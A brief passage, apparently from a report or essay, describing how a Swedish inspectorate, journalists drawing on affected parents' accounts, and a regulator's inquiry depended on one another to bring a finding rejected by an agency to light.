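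In Sweden, these different kinds of investigators needed one another. The inspectorate had the data, but the agency rejected its finding. Journalists combined the same data with accounts from affected parents, and their article helped prompt the regulator's inquiry.
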